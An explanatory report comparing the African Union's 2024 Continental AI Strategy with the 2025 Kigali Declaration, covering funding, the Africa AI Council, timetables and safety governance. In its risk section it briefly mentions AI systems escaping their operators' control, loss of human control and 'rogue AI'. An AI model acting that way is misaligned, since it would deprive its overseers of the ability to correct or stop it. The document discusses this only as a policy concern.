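# The Kigali AI Summit, the African Union's Continental AI Strategy and National AI Policies

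## How the two texts came about and what standing they have

Two documents state a common African policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy (the Continental Strategy) is a plan of about 60 pages that African Union ministers endorsed in Accra, Ghana, in July 2024. The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence (the Declaration) is a statement of a few pages that ministers and officials signed at a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, on 4 April 2025. The signatories aligned the Declaration with the Continental Strategy, and mostly the same governments support both. Different organisations produced the two texts, and neither is a treaty.

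The African Union has 55 member states and is headquartered in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. Its heads of state meet as the Assembly. The Executive Council prepares the Assembly's decisions and makes many itself. It consists of foreign ministers or other ministers whom governments designate, according to a Union notice in TVC News' *AU to hold 48th Executive Council session February in Addis Ababa*. The AU Commission, the Union's secretariat, drafts policies and coordinates the work that follows. Agenda 2063 is the Union's long-term development plan. It sets out seven "aspirations", and nearly every African Union policy text refers to it.

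Two other organisations matter for the Kigali text. Smart Africa is an alliance of African states and partners that promotes digital development. It is separate from the African Union, although the AU Commission co-chairs its steering committee with the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR Rwanda) works on technology policy with the World Economic Forum.

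### From Sharm el-Sheikh to Accra

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) traces its origins, in its introduction, to a 2019 meeting in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt. There the Union's committee of communication and technology ministers asked member states to set up a working group on AI. The group was to study a common African stance, a continent-wide framework for building skills and capacity, and a think tank that would recommend joint projects.

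Four years later, in November 2023, the same committee approved a conceptual framework with the main elements of a strategy. The Executive Council endorsed the framework in February 2024 and asked the AU Commission to "expedite" the full strategy and a roadmap for carrying it out. The African Union's *Decision on the Reports of the Specialized Technical Committees (STCs)* (2024) lists the framework among many other items, including a child online safety policy and a study on digitalising postal services.

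In April 2024 the African Union Commission held online consultations on the strategy, covering four topics: the benefits of AI, its risks and ethical governance, African capabilities, and regional and international cooperation. A task force guided the drafting. Its members came from the Commission, the Union's development agency and other specialised bodies, the Union's AI working group, the regional economic communities (blocs such as ECOWAS in West Africa) and two United Nations bodies, UNESCO and the Economic Commission for Africa. UNESCO also gave technical support. One of the listed contributors was on the staff of Smart Africa, and the strategy lists Smart Africa's earlier *AI for Africa Blueprint* among the regional initiatives that preceded it.

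The technology ministers considered the draft at an online session on 11–13 June 2024, with more than 130 ministers and experts attending. They unanimously endorsed it along with the African Digital Compact, a broader statement on digital policy. According to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024), they also mandated the Union to organise a continental AI summit.

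Despite the word "adopt" in that headline, the text still had to go to the Executive Council. The Council endorsed it at its session in Accra on 18–19 July 2024, five months after asking for it to be hurried along. The African Union's *Decisions* (2024) record three sets of requests that came with the endorsement:

- Member states should support the implementation of the Continental Strategy and promote it in global negotiations on AI governance.
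- The Commission should organise "an African Conference on AI in 2025", write further AI strategies for sectors such as health and agriculture, and send the Continental Strategy to the United Nations Secretary-General.
- Development banks, other partners and the private sector should mobilise resources.

The finished document has an executive summary, an account of AI in Africa, the strategy proper and a short part on implementation, with an annex starting on page 62. The summary lists five focus areas: harnessing AI's benefits, addressing its risks, building capabilities, fostering cooperation and stimulating investment. It also lists fifteen action areas, from AI governance and public-sector adoption to technical standards and international partnerships. The body has six focus areas because it covers governance and regulation in a separate chapter, while the summary places governance under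 risk. The difference has little effect on the substance, but it explains why descriptions of the Continental Strategy give different numbers of focus areas.

### The Kigali summit

The Global AI Summit on Africa took place in Kigali on 3 and 4 April 2025. C4IR Rwanda and Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation hosted it in collaboration with the World Economic Forum (C4IR Rwanda, *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025*, 2025). The theme was "AI and Africa's Demographic Dividend: Reimagining Economic Opportunities for Africa's Workforce", and much of the programme dealt with jobs, skills, data, infrastructure, farming and health. The organisers counted more than 2,000 delegates of at least 97 nationalities. Brookings' *AI is not Africa's savior* gives almost 2,000, and *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means*, in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, gives "over 1,000". The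 organisers counted 1,000 international delegates, so the newspaper may have meant only those.

Crystal Rugege, the head of C4IR Rwanda, unveiled the Declaration at the close of the summit. Omilana (2025), in *Historic Declaration On Artificial Intelligence Launched At Global AI Summit On Africa*, describes it as a joint effort of more than 50 countries "facilitated by" the Kenyan firm Qhala, Smart Africa and C4IR Rwanda. The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025) names the same three organisations. "Facilitated" is vague, so it is unclear which of them drafted the text and how much the governments changed. Both accounts also mention Gates Foundation support for the launch at the summit, but this is not enough to conclude that the foundation paid for the drafting.

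Was this the summit that the technology ministers had asked for in June 2024? It looks like an obvious match: a continental meeting on AI, held in the year that the Executive Council had named. The evidence points the other way. The ministers had given the job to the African Union, and the Council gave it to the AU Commission, but in Kigali the Commission's people came as speakers. Its commissioner for infrastructure and energy, Lerato Mataboge, gave a keynote. Its chairperson, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, sat on a panel with the presidents of Rwanda and Togo. The African Union (2025) put out a statement on 5 April about Youssouf's appearance, and it is almost entirely about the Continental Strategy. It contains no claim to have organised the summit and no mention of the Declaration, which the Union had signed the day before. (The statement may of course have been written with only the panel in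 view.)

Six weeks later the Commission held its own AI meeting, a "High-Level Policy Dialogue" in Addis Ababa, with the Ethiopian government and the Institute for Security Studies, an African research institute. Participants came from more than 40 African countries. The African Union's press release, *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025), describes the event as building on the Continental Strategy and does not mention the Kigali summit. In April 2026 ministers on the Union's Peace and Security Council, its standing body on conflict, adopted a text on AI that does not mention it either. That text, the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), acknowledges the Addis Ababa dialogue and a startup conference held in Algiers in December 2024, so a narrow focus on security can't fully explain the omission.

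The Kigali summit was therefore a separate initiative, which Rwanda led and the African Union joined. The Addis Ababa dialogue is a better candidate for the conference that the Council requested, because the Commission convened it in 2025. This is an inference, since the press release does not link the dialogue to the Accra request.

### Who signed the Declaration

The official text of the Declaration lists 54 signatories: 52 states, the African Union and Smart Africa. AI Expo Africa reproduces the text in *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), crediting C4IR Rwanda as the source. *Artificial Intelligence & Technology In International Law* (2025), a newsletter from the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law, gives the same breakdown. Werner's *African Leaders Sign Landmark AI Declaration in Kigali, Pledge $60 Billion Fund* (2025) and Matata's *Africa's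 journey toward ethical AI adoption* wrongly report that all 55 African Union members endorsed the Declaration.

The three member states missing from the list are the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic. The first is easy to overlook because the list includes its smaller neighbour, the "Republic of the Congo" (Congo-Brazzaville). Tanzania is missing even though C4IR Rwanda had the country's education minister among the summit's speakers, so attendance is a poor guide to signature. The mistaken figure of 55 may come from treating the African Union's own signature as that of every member, but the list has one entry for the Union, as an organisation, and a separate entry for each signatory state.

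### What standing the texts have

The Continental Strategy is a policy document that the Executive Council endorsed in a decision. A proviso near the top of that decision states that it "should not bear any financial, legal and structural implications to the Union". The proviso covers the whole decision, which also deals with youth policy and the African Games, and the Council had used almost the same words in February 2024 for a decision whose subjects included fertiliser and road transport. It is a standard guard against committees of ministers creating budgets and offices without proper approval, and should not be read as a sign of any particular doubt about AI. Although the Continental Strategy calls for new money and new bodies, endorsement alone did not give it a budget line or a new institution.

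The proviso concerns the Union and does not settle what member states must do. The Council "requests" that they "support the implementation" of the Continental Strategy, but sets no deadline or penalty. A treaty, by contrast, binds only the states that ratify it. In the February 2024 decision, for example, the Council noted that 44 states had ratified the Maputo Protocol on women's rights and encouraged the other eleven to consider doing so. States do not ratify the Continental Strategy. It takes effect inside a country only when the government turns it into its own strategy, policy or law, a process the Union calls domestication. In the foreword, Amani Abou-Zeid, then the responsible commissioner, urged governments to speed this up.

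The Declaration looks more like a treaty than the Continental Strategy does. It opens with a formal preamble, most of its commitments begin "We shall", and it closes with "ministers and officials, duly authorized to that effect" signing at Kigali. But it lacks the provisions that would make those promises enforceable. It has no clause on ratification or entry into force, no definition of AI (the Continental Strategy has one), no timetable, no duty to report and no procedure for disputes. Deneys' *A is for Africa*, a law firm's commentary, puts its length at five pages, including the French version. The Declaration sets out three principles, three objectives and seven groups of commitments, including a $60 billion Africa AI Fund and an Africa AI Council. Backer (2025), in *The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence /La Déclaration Africaine sur l'Intelligence Artificielle*, treats it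 as a framework of principles and pledges whose fulfilment "will be the next task". That seems right, because a signature here is a political commitment that other governments and the public can hold a minister to, but that a court cannot enforce.

### How the Declaration ties itself to the Continental Strategy

The Declaration refers to the Continental Strategy twice, for different purposes. In the preamble, the signatories recognise the potential of AI "as outlined, and in alignment with" five earlier texts. The Continental Strategy comes first, followed by Smart Africa's blueprint, the African Union's data policy framework, its convention on cybersecurity and personal data, and the United Nations' Global Digital Compact. The list presents the Declaration as building on these texts. Partnership on AI took part in the summit, and its account, *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa*, likewise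 describes the Declaration as pooling components of earlier strategies. The preamble doesn't rank the five texts or specify what happens where they differ.

The other reference, in commitment 3.6 on governance, has more practical content. The signatories promise to support national AI policies and governance frameworks "aligned with the African Union AI Continental Strategy". Smart Africa's blueprint is no longer mentioned, so the Continental Strategy is the only text that national policies are supposed to match. In Accra, the ministers of the 52 states had only been asked for support. Here the states' own representatives endorsed the idea that national policy should follow the continental text.

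The step is small because the commitment is to "support adopting" such policies, not to adopt them. The Declaration also sets no test for whether national policies align with the Continental Strategy, and it does not assign the AU Commission or anyone else to check.

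## Development commitments, money and institutions

The promise about national policies is one of seven groups of commitments in the Declaration. The other six deal with what African countries need to build and sell AI: trained people, data, computing power, a market, money and a body to coordinate the work. The Continental Strategy covers all of these in far more detail, but it mostly recommends supporting, promoting or assessing things, while the signatories in Kigali promised to establish, deploy or adopt them themselves.

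| Declaration's heading | Continental Strategy (2024) | Declaration (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | Training from primary school to the workplace; policies to keep talent in Africa | Curricula for young people and universities; stronger PhD programmes; AI literacy for citizens |
| Data | National data policies; regional data pools; easier sharing across borders | A framework for open datasets and open AI models; standard formats and encryption |
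| Compute | Research on infrastructure needs; forums to encourage investment | Sovereign compute for all regions; linked regional data centres; affordable access for universities and startups |
| Market | Harmonised tax and intellectual property law; support for startups | Regional startup hubs; "Africa-first" procurement; a sandbox tied to the continental free-trade area |
| Investment | Mainly African public and private money; a regional fund of no stated size | A $60 billion fund from public, private and philanthropic sources |
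| Institutional cooperation | Coordination by the AU Commission, with an advisory board | The Africa AI Council, under Smart Africa's Steering Committee |

### Skills, sectors, data, computing and markets

The Declaration covers skills more narrowly than the African Union's strategy. The strategy includes tailored training for school dropouts and unemployed young people, courses for judges, journalists and diplomats, and retraining for workers whose jobs are at risk. The Declaration makes no commitment on retraining, an odd omission given that the summit's theme was Africa's workforce. It puts more weight on research, through PhD programmes and international partnerships. It also doesn't address how to keep trained people in Africa, although a "pipeline" of practitioners is worth much less to the continent if many of them leave.

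The sector programmes shrink the most between the Continental Strategy and the Declaration. The Strategy has separate sections on agriculture, health, education and climate adaptation, and in each field it proposes centres of excellence to study existing uses of AI and share the results. It also proposes specific actions, including health tools for infectious diseases and for mothers and children, checks on AI products before schools adopt them, and early-warning systems for floods and droughts. The Declaration mentions these four fields only once, as examples of sectors that need datasets. The signatories may have relied on their general alignment with the Strategy to cover the rest. Even so, their commitments are mostly about the inputs to AI, with little on how farmers, patients or pupils would come to use it.

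The Declaration and the Continental Strategy are similar on data because both build on the African Union's data policy framework. The Declaration's main addition is open AI models, which the Strategy's actions on data and computing do not include. The term usually refers to models whose developers publish the trained parameters, so that a university or startup can run and adapt them on its own machines. The signatories also promised to protect intellectual property and secure "equitable benefits" from African data. These aims partly conflict with openness, because a foreign company can train on an open dataset of Hausa speech as easily as a Nigerian one can. The Declaration has no rule for deciding which data to open.

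The Kigali signatories went further beyond the African Union's earlier text on computing power than on any other subject. The African Union had reported that Africa had 1.8% of the world's larger data centres in 2023 and that supply met about 10% of the continent's demand, but the actions it proposed were research and awareness-raising. The signatories promised to ensure the deployment of "distributed sovereign compute", meaning computing capacity spread across the continent and under African control, and to connect regional data centres through a high-speed network.

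The compute commitment specifies no capacity, sites or dates. It also leaves out electricity, which the Continental Strategy treats as a precondition because power cuts are common in most African countries and many users rely on generators. News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) reports that about 600 million Africans lack reliable electricity. Without a plan for power, the commitment is better read as an aim than as a project. It is also unclear what counts as African control, for example whether capacity in a Kenyan data centre is sovereign if an American company owns the chips.

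Under the signatories' "Africa-first" procurement policy, governments would buy African AI first and use the African Continental Free Trade Area, an agreement to reduce trade barriers between African states, to help suppliers expand across borders. The African Union's plan mentions the free-trade area as a large future market for startups and separately asks for procurement rules that are fair and friendly to innovation. The signatories combined these ideas and added the preference for African AI. This could matter a lot to small firms, for which a government contract may be the largest sale available. But the text doesn't define an African supplier, so a local reseller of a foreign model might qualify. For suppliers to expand across borders, governments would also have to buy from firms in other African countries, not only their own.

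The AfCFTA "regulatory sandbox" is a more practical idea. This is a supervised setting in which a company may test a product under relaxed or adapted rules. The Continental Strategy also recommends sandboxes but doesn't link them to the trade area. A shared sandbox could spare a health startup from repeating its trials in every country if national regulators agreed to accept the results, but the Declaration doesn't commit them to do so.

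### The $60 billion fund and other money

The Continental Strategy says AI development in Africa should rest mainly on investment by African governments and companies, to secure "sovereign AI capabilities". The same passage calls financing from Africa's private sector "insignificant", so this is more a hope than a description of current funding. The document also proposes a financing strategy, two forums on financing responsible AI between 2025 and 2030, and a regional fund. The fund would draw on regional and international development funds as well as private and philanthropic money, which partly departs from the principle of relying on African investors.

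The Africa AI Fund looks like a much larger version of that regional fund. It would invest in infrastructure, companies, training and research. The Declaration, as AI Expo Africa reproduces it, does not break down the $60 billion, set a period for raising or spending it, name an institution to manage it, or divide the cost between governments, companies and donors. Most of the commitments begin "We shall", but the Fund "will be established", and the text does not specify who will establish it.

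If governments supplied a third of the Fund's target and the 52 signatory states split that share equally, each would owe about $385 million. With sums this large, a contribution formula matters, because countries as different as Nigeria and São Tomé and Príncipe would not be expected to pay the same amount. News Ghana cites African Development Bank figures that put average public debt at 66% of GDP in 2024, with more than 20 countries in debt distress or at high risk of it. It also reports that African startups raised a little over $200 million in AI-related funding in two years. The Fund's target is about 300 times that, so finding enough companies ready to absorb the money could be as hard as raising it.

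In January 2026 the Fund remained "largely on paper", according to News Ghana. The previous May, a Senegalese official had told reporters to expect nothing concrete before the next African Union summit, while a Moroccan representative was somewhat encouraged that the Fund at least had a figure attached. The News Ghana article contains mistakes, such as counting the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the signatories and describing the membership of the Africa AI Council as unclear two months after Smart Africa had published it. Its account of the Fund is more credible, because the Declaration gives no formula or timetable.

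The Africa AI Fund had probably not begun to invest by late 2026. *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, proposed a separate $10 billion Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund to anchor a wider $50 billion. There would be less reason to propose this if the $60 billion Africa AI Fund were already operating. This is an inference from the lack of any reported launch, not from a statement by Smart Africa or the governments.

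The AI 10 Billion Initiative, which the African Development Bank and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) launched at a forum in Nairobi in February 2026, is further along. It has three stages: a study of where AI could raise a country's productivity, preparation of public and private projects for financing, and a platform that brings governments and investors together. The partners will start with five countries and expand to twenty by the end of 2027, according to UNDP (2026). Their teams met in Abidjan in October 2026 to move the initiative "from launch to delivery", so it too was at an early stage.

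The initiative's partners speak of "orchestrating" $1 billion a year for a decade. They believe the capital already exists among governments, development banks and investors but lacks a shared focus. The initiative is therefore not a $10 billion fund, despite its name. UNDP says it could contribute to 25 million jobs and to a projected $1 trillion increase in Africa's GDP by 2035. Those figures depend on AI spreading widely through African economies, so they are a poor guide to what the initiative would achieve by itself.

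UNDP's announcement doesn't mention the Africa AI Fund, and nothing indicates that the initiative is part of it. Their purposes overlap, and a future manager of the Fund could count the same investments towards the Kigali target, but the full $10 billion would cover only a sixth of that target. The initiative fits better with the Executive Council's request in Accra that development banks mobilise resources for the Continental Strategy. Unlike the Fund, it has two established institutions with staff, a method and a first group of countries.

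Some of the money on offer comes from outside the continent. The United Arab Emirates is backing a $1 billion initiative for AI in African education, agriculture and infrastructure, according to Njaaga's *UAE commits $1 billion to AI projects in Africa*. Such offers are hard to refuse, but they move the continent away from the African-financed development that the African Union described in 2024.

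### The AU Commission and the Africa AI Council

Under the Continental Strategy, the AU Commission coordinates the work, and member states have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for domestication. An advisory board would support both with technical assistance, training for policymakers, and research on governance and AI's social and economic effects. The plan does not specify who would sit on the board.

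Before the Kigali summit, Smart Africa had already announced the Africa AI Council in Rabat, Morocco, on 4 February 2025. The Council would bring together members from government, business, universities and civil society and act as a "catalyst" alongside national and continental efforts (TechAfrica News, 2025). Smart Africa's Steering Committee approved the Council at a session in Kigali, which *40 African Nations Unite to Form AI Council* (Njoya, 2025) dates to 3 April. The Declaration's signatories endorsed this decision the next day and left the Council under the Steering Committee.

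Smart Africa had planned to present all 15 members of the Africa AI Council at the Kigali summit, according to ITWeb Africa's *Smart Africa unveils the Africa AI Council*. The Steering Committee instead asked Smart Africa's secretariat to consult member states and bring a plan for running the Council to a summit expected in July, as CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council* reports. The members were named in November 2025, after a call for nominations drew more than 400 applications. Smart Africa, the AU Commission and the International Telecommunication Union ran the selection.

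The press release in allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025) lists seven ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The eight independent members are:

- executives of Google, Microsoft and the telecoms company Orange
- the Africa director of the Gates Foundation
- the head of the AI company InstaDeep
- the director of the Masakhane African Languages Hub
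- Vukosi Marivate, a data scientist at the University of Pretoria
- the editor of Tunisie Haut Débit, a media outlet

The Council's mandate is to provide "strategic, actionable recommendations", which makes it an advisory body. But CIO Africa describes it as leading "continental coordination", and News Ghana describes it as overseeing the Africa AI Fund. The Declaration gives it no role in the Fund.

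The Africa AI Council has a thin public record. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) reported on 3 March that the members had first met in person on the sidelines of MWC Barcelona, a telecoms trade fair. The "key outcomes" were progress on coordinated policy, capacity building and partnerships, and included no decision or document.

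The next reported step came on 1 December 2026, when Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched an AI Leaders Collective to support the Council's working groups. Officials, researchers and companies will work in short "sprints", each on one question raised by a working group. Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) notes that the organisers gave no dates for the first sprints and no method for choosing participants. Some work may have been unpublicised, but a year after Smart Africa named the Council's members, the known results were one meeting, six working groups and a network to support them.

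The working groups cover infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance, which are the Declaration's first six headings in a different order. The Declaration can therefore serve as the Council's work programme. The match is unsurprising because Qhala and C4IR Rwanda, which facilitated the Declaration with Smart Africa, also agreed to help Smart Africa design the Council's strategy and secretariat. According to ITWeb Africa, Qhala raised start-up money from the Gates Foundation to help Smart Africa write the Council's strategic plan.

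Africa may not need both the Council and the African Union's proposed advisory board, because both would advise governments on AI across the continent. The Declaration also endorses a scientific panel. Smart Africa is smaller than the African Union. Its board had 42 heads of state when it established the Council, so at least ten of the Declaration's 52 signatory states had no leader on it. Open rivalry is unlikely because the AU Commission co-chairs the Steering Committee and helped choose the members. The greater risk is probably that each organisation waits for the other to act, or that governments receive two sets of advice and follow neither.

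Corporate influence is a more serious problem. Half of the independent members come from three large foreign companies and an American foundation, which also helped fund the planning of the Council. Google and Microsoft executives sit on the Council, which advises on "Africa-first" procurement and sovereign compute, and both companies could lose business if governments took those policies seriously. Smart Africa's announcement included no rules on conflicts of interest. The membership list has no trade union, consumer group or human rights organisation, although the Declaration names civil society as one of the Council's sources of expertise.

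Critics had already made a similar complaint about the Kigali summit. Kiito Shilongo, who convened an alternative online forum, pointed out that the summit was invitation-only and mainly for corporate and regulatory players, according to the University of Sheffield's *Pioneering new approaches to AI through participation*. By October 2026 there was a separate Africa Public Interest AI Council to advise governments on matters such as public participation, local languages and data ownership, Njaaga reports in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* This may give the public a better hearing, though it also adds another council.

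There is still a good case for a mixed body. Governments can't build data centres or language datasets by decree, and people who run networks or train models know what is feasible. Seven ministers can also try an idea in their own countries without waiting for 55 states to agree. Qhala's chief executive, Shikoh Gitau, described African AI as "fragmented and underfunded" in ITWeb Africa's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund*, and a small group with money and technical knowledge might help with both problems. But this case depends heavily on speed, and the Council has not been fast. Nine months passed between its announcement and the naming of its members, and about four more before they met in person. If it starts publishing recommendations in 2027, outsiders will at least be able to see whose interests they serve.

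### The Continental Strategy's timetable

The African Union planned to carry out the Continental Strategy in two phases between 2025 and 2030. Phase 1, in 2025 and 2026, is mostly preparation. The AU Commission and member states are supposed to write national strategies, set up governance frameworks, raise money, train staff, create the advisory board and designate the centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027, and the "core projects" start with phase 2 in 2028. The Declaration has no timetable, so it's unclear whether its signatories expected their data centres and startup hubs before 2028.

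The executive summary also calls for the AU Commission to produce a five-year implementation plan that accounts for the large differences between countries in electricity, connectivity, skills and data. The plan matters because the Continental Strategy rarely assigns an action to a particular office and gives few actions a deadline or a cost. It is unclear whether the Commission has completed the plan or set up the advisory board.

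The Commission has kept the subject on its agenda. At a High-Level Policy Dialogue in Addis Ababa, its commissioner, Lerato Mataboge, listed gaps in infrastructure, skills, datasets and funding, and said that Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt had received over 83% of AI startup funding in the first quarter of 2025. News Ghana dates this event to December 2025, but the title and the first-quarter figure fit the dialogue of May 2025 better, so the article may have the date wrong and there may have been only one meeting.

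Phase 1 ends in December 2026, and the 2027 review is supposed to refine the indicators and improve implementation. The African Union also planned a readiness index and an online dashboard to track each country's progress. Without a finished implementation plan, the reviewers would have to judge progress against fifteen action areas, most of them so broad that a government could claim to have started on them after doing very little, such as holding a workshop.

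## Risk, safety and governance provisions

The Continental Strategy covers the risks of AI at length, with chapters on regulation and safety and proposals for several new bodies. The Declaration has only one principle on safeguards and a few related clauses. By late 2026 the two differed mostly in their text rather than in practice, because only one of the African Union's proposed safety and security bodies was clearly operating.

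### Four classes of risk

The African Union divides the main risks into four classes:

- Environmental risks come from the energy, water and hardware that AI uses. Data centres, for example, need fresh water for cooling, sometimes in regions that are already short of it.
- System-level risks are bias and loss of privacy. An AI system that learns from biased data can repeat the discrimination in it.
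- Structural risks affect whole economies and societies. Automation may destroy jobs, and people without digital skills may fall further behind.
- Risks to African values include disinformation, election manipulation and unlawful surveillance. AI systems may also misrepresent indigenous knowledge.

Some of the risks of AI have already materialised in Africa. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that a self-described youth organisation had used to generate comments about Ghana's presidential election. It also reports that a chatbot run by the telecoms company MTN has affected how many call-centre staff the company employs.

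The African Union's four classes of risk mostly describe what AI may damage. Segun and colleagues instead follow the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that groups risks by how they arise: malicious use, malfunction and systemic effects. The difference matters for AI systems that escape their operators' control, which the review counts as a malfunction but which have no obvious place in the African Union's classes.

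The Continental Strategy's measures also don't match its list of risks very well. The chapter on minimising risk has one part on gender, inclusion and diversity and another on safety and security, but neither contains any action on emissions, water use or electronic waste. The chapter on skills covers job losses, and its main remedy is to assess labour-market effects and develop national policies.

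### Safety, security and human control

In the Continental Strategy, AI systems are safe and secure if "non-authorised and maleficent actors" cannot get into them, no data breaches occur, and operators quickly find and contain any that do. This is close to ordinary computer security. Researchers usually use "AI safety" more broadly, to include harm from systems that behave in ways their developers did not intend, even when no one has broken into them.

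The African Union also lists threats from generative AI, citing a UK government paper written ahead of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The threats include cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse images, synthetic media that erode trust in government, and physical dangers as AI enters critical infrastructure and military systems. The African Union adds autonomous weapons and the risk that an AI system could wrongly predict a conflict, leading one state to raise its military readiness and its rivals to respond, making the predicted conflict more likely.

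The Strategy mentions "existential risks" in its chapter on global governance, where the AU Commission is to lead Africa's part in international debates about them, but it does not define the term. It also calls for African-led research on AI's long-term risks. That research could cover human extinction or a permanent loss of control, though the Strategy doesn't name either as a subject.

The Continental Strategy barely addresses loss of human control. Its review of earlier African initiatives describes Resolution 473, which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted in 2021. The resolution calls on states to maintain human control over AI and proposes making this a human rights principle. None of the Strategy's own safety actions includes this. The closest is a general request that governments develop rules for "advanced and complex AI Systems".

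When technology ministers considered the draft strategy in June 2024, Nthati Moorosi, the Lesotho minister who chaired the committee's bureau, referred to the "alignment problem", the difficulty of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. The African Union reported at the time that she wanted the global community to consider Africa's needs when addressing it. She was concerned with who has a say in the solution, and the final strategy contains no technical work on alignment.

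African officials use "existential" in different senses. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) summarises a February 2026 roundtable at which Kenya's special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, accepted that some scientists should study rogue AI. He argued that Africa faced more immediate existential threats to democracy, social harmony and human agency. This is a reasonable order of priorities for a government with few specialists. But using one word for both kinds of threat can hide a difference between them, since a country can recover from a manipulated election but might not recover from losing control of very capable AI.

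### Laws, oversight and new bodies

Under the governance chapter, governments should first enact, enforce and where necessary amend their laws in areas such as data protection, consumer rights, cybersecurity and competition. They should then look for gaps in areas such as protection for gig workers, standards for public purchases of AI, and approval of AI as a medical device. New regulation should be "risk-based", which generally means stricter duties for more dangerous uses. Independent institutions would monitor how organisations use AI, enforce standards and provide redress to people who suffer harm.

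This order is sensible for countries with small regulators. A data protection authority can already act against a lender that misuses personal data, without waiting for parliament to pass an AI law. But governments are also a likely source of harm. Segun and colleagues cite activists in Zimbabwe and Uganda who fear that the authorities will use facial recognition against opponents. An oversight body that depends on the same government for its budget and appointments may do little to prevent such misuse, and the Continental Strategy sets no test for whether an oversight body is independent.

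*An In-Depth Analysis of the AU-AI Continental Strategy*, by CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, warns that digital systems could entrench the corruption and mismanagement that have already weakened confidence in African governments. CIPIT also argues that the drafting process gave too little weight to the most vulnerable users, although experts from across the continent took part.

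Alongside national regulators, the African Union proposed several bodies and tools for the continent or for member states:

| Proposal | Purpose | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group on peace and security | Assess AI's effects on conflict and security | At work; main study unfinished in April 2026 |
| Centre of excellence on AI safety and security | Analyse risks to digital systems, democracy and infrastructure | No known designation |
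| Annual Conference on AI Safety and Security | Build capacity and share experience | No known meeting |
| Regional AI Ethics Board | Review plans for new large-scale AI systems | No known members |
| Public AI registers | List systems in use, people affected, incidents and ways to complain | Left to member states |
| Bounty contests and red-teaming | Reward people who find bias or serious faults, including by attacking systems deliberately | No known continental scheme |

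The lack of an announcement is weak evidence by itself, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. In August 2025 Segun and colleagues called for an African AI safety institute and a yearly African Union forum on safety, and reported that no African country hosted a dedicated safety institute or office. Only 26.8% of the states in the data they used showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. Speakers at the February 2026 roundtable were still asking for African safety institutes. Two months later the African Union Peace and Security Council directed the AU Commission to "explore" a centre of excellence on AI in general, which would be surprising if a specialised safety centre were already running.

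The expert group exists as the AU Advisory Group on AI. According to the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI*, it brings together regional representatives, African Union departments, United Nations partners and think tanks for a renewable four-year term. Its remit includes cybersecurity, misinformation and ethical AI in military operations, and it reports every six months. The Continental Strategy is probably only part of the reason the group was created, since the group followed a Peace and Security Council meeting held on 13 June 2024, five weeks before the Executive Council endorsed the Strategy.

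By April 2026 the group had made progress on a policy brief. The Peace and Security Council asked the AU Commission to speed up a comprehensive study and a Common African Position on AI's effects on peace, security, democracy and development. It also called for governance frameworks in line with "meaningful human control", the principle that people should keep real authority over decisions to use force. That call goes further than the Continental Strategy, but it is only a request for future rules.

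*From Optimism to AI Realism* (Dersso and Habu, 2026) describes that meeting as the start of a more sober approach. It still calls for the Peace and Security Council to pay more attention to autonomous weapons, AI-driven drones and algorithmic targeting, because drones have become a preferred weapon in several African conflicts. It also warns that different parts of the African Union are producing separate AI policies. CIPIT made a similar complaint when it reviewed the Continental Strategy, which followed a white paper and a roadmap from the Union's development agency.

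The Regional AI Ethics Board is the boldest of the proposals not yet implemented. It would review applications from research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with a significant potential impact on African societies. This resembles licensing, but the Strategy doesn't define "large-scale" or let the board refuse applications. A more basic problem is that companies outside Africa develop most of the largest models that Africans use, and they would have no obvious reason to apply. A body that tested models before African governments bought them would have more leverage.

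Public registers of AI incidents might achieve more at lower cost. At the roundtable, Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy specialist at the United Nations, said that existing incident databases cover Africa so poorly that a search for "Africa" leads to material on African Americans. She mentioned automated grading systems that had harmed students at African universities. Governments can hardly regulate such failures well if nobody records them. They would also need to require institutions to report incidents, because few will voluntarily disclose that their software marked students unfairly.

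### What the Declaration provides

The Declaration's main provision on risk is its second guiding principle. It calls for safeguards to prevent harm and to protect privacy, ethics, transparency and explainability, while giving priority to human dignity, rights, freedoms and the environment. It does not assign anyone to put these safeguards in place.

The preamble also refers to the "foundational outcomes" of the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. Bletchley was the first international summit on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and several governments set up safety institutes after it. The signatories did not choose any particular outcome of these summits to carry out or call for an African safety institute.

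They did endorse an African AI Scientific Panel of experts from the continent and the diaspora, which would "advocate for" evidence-based research on the risks, opportunities and socio-economic effects of AI in Africa to inform policymakers. The wording does not make clear whether the panel would assess the evidence itself or only encourage others to. The clause appears under talent rather than governance and does not specify the panel's size, appointing body or publication schedule.

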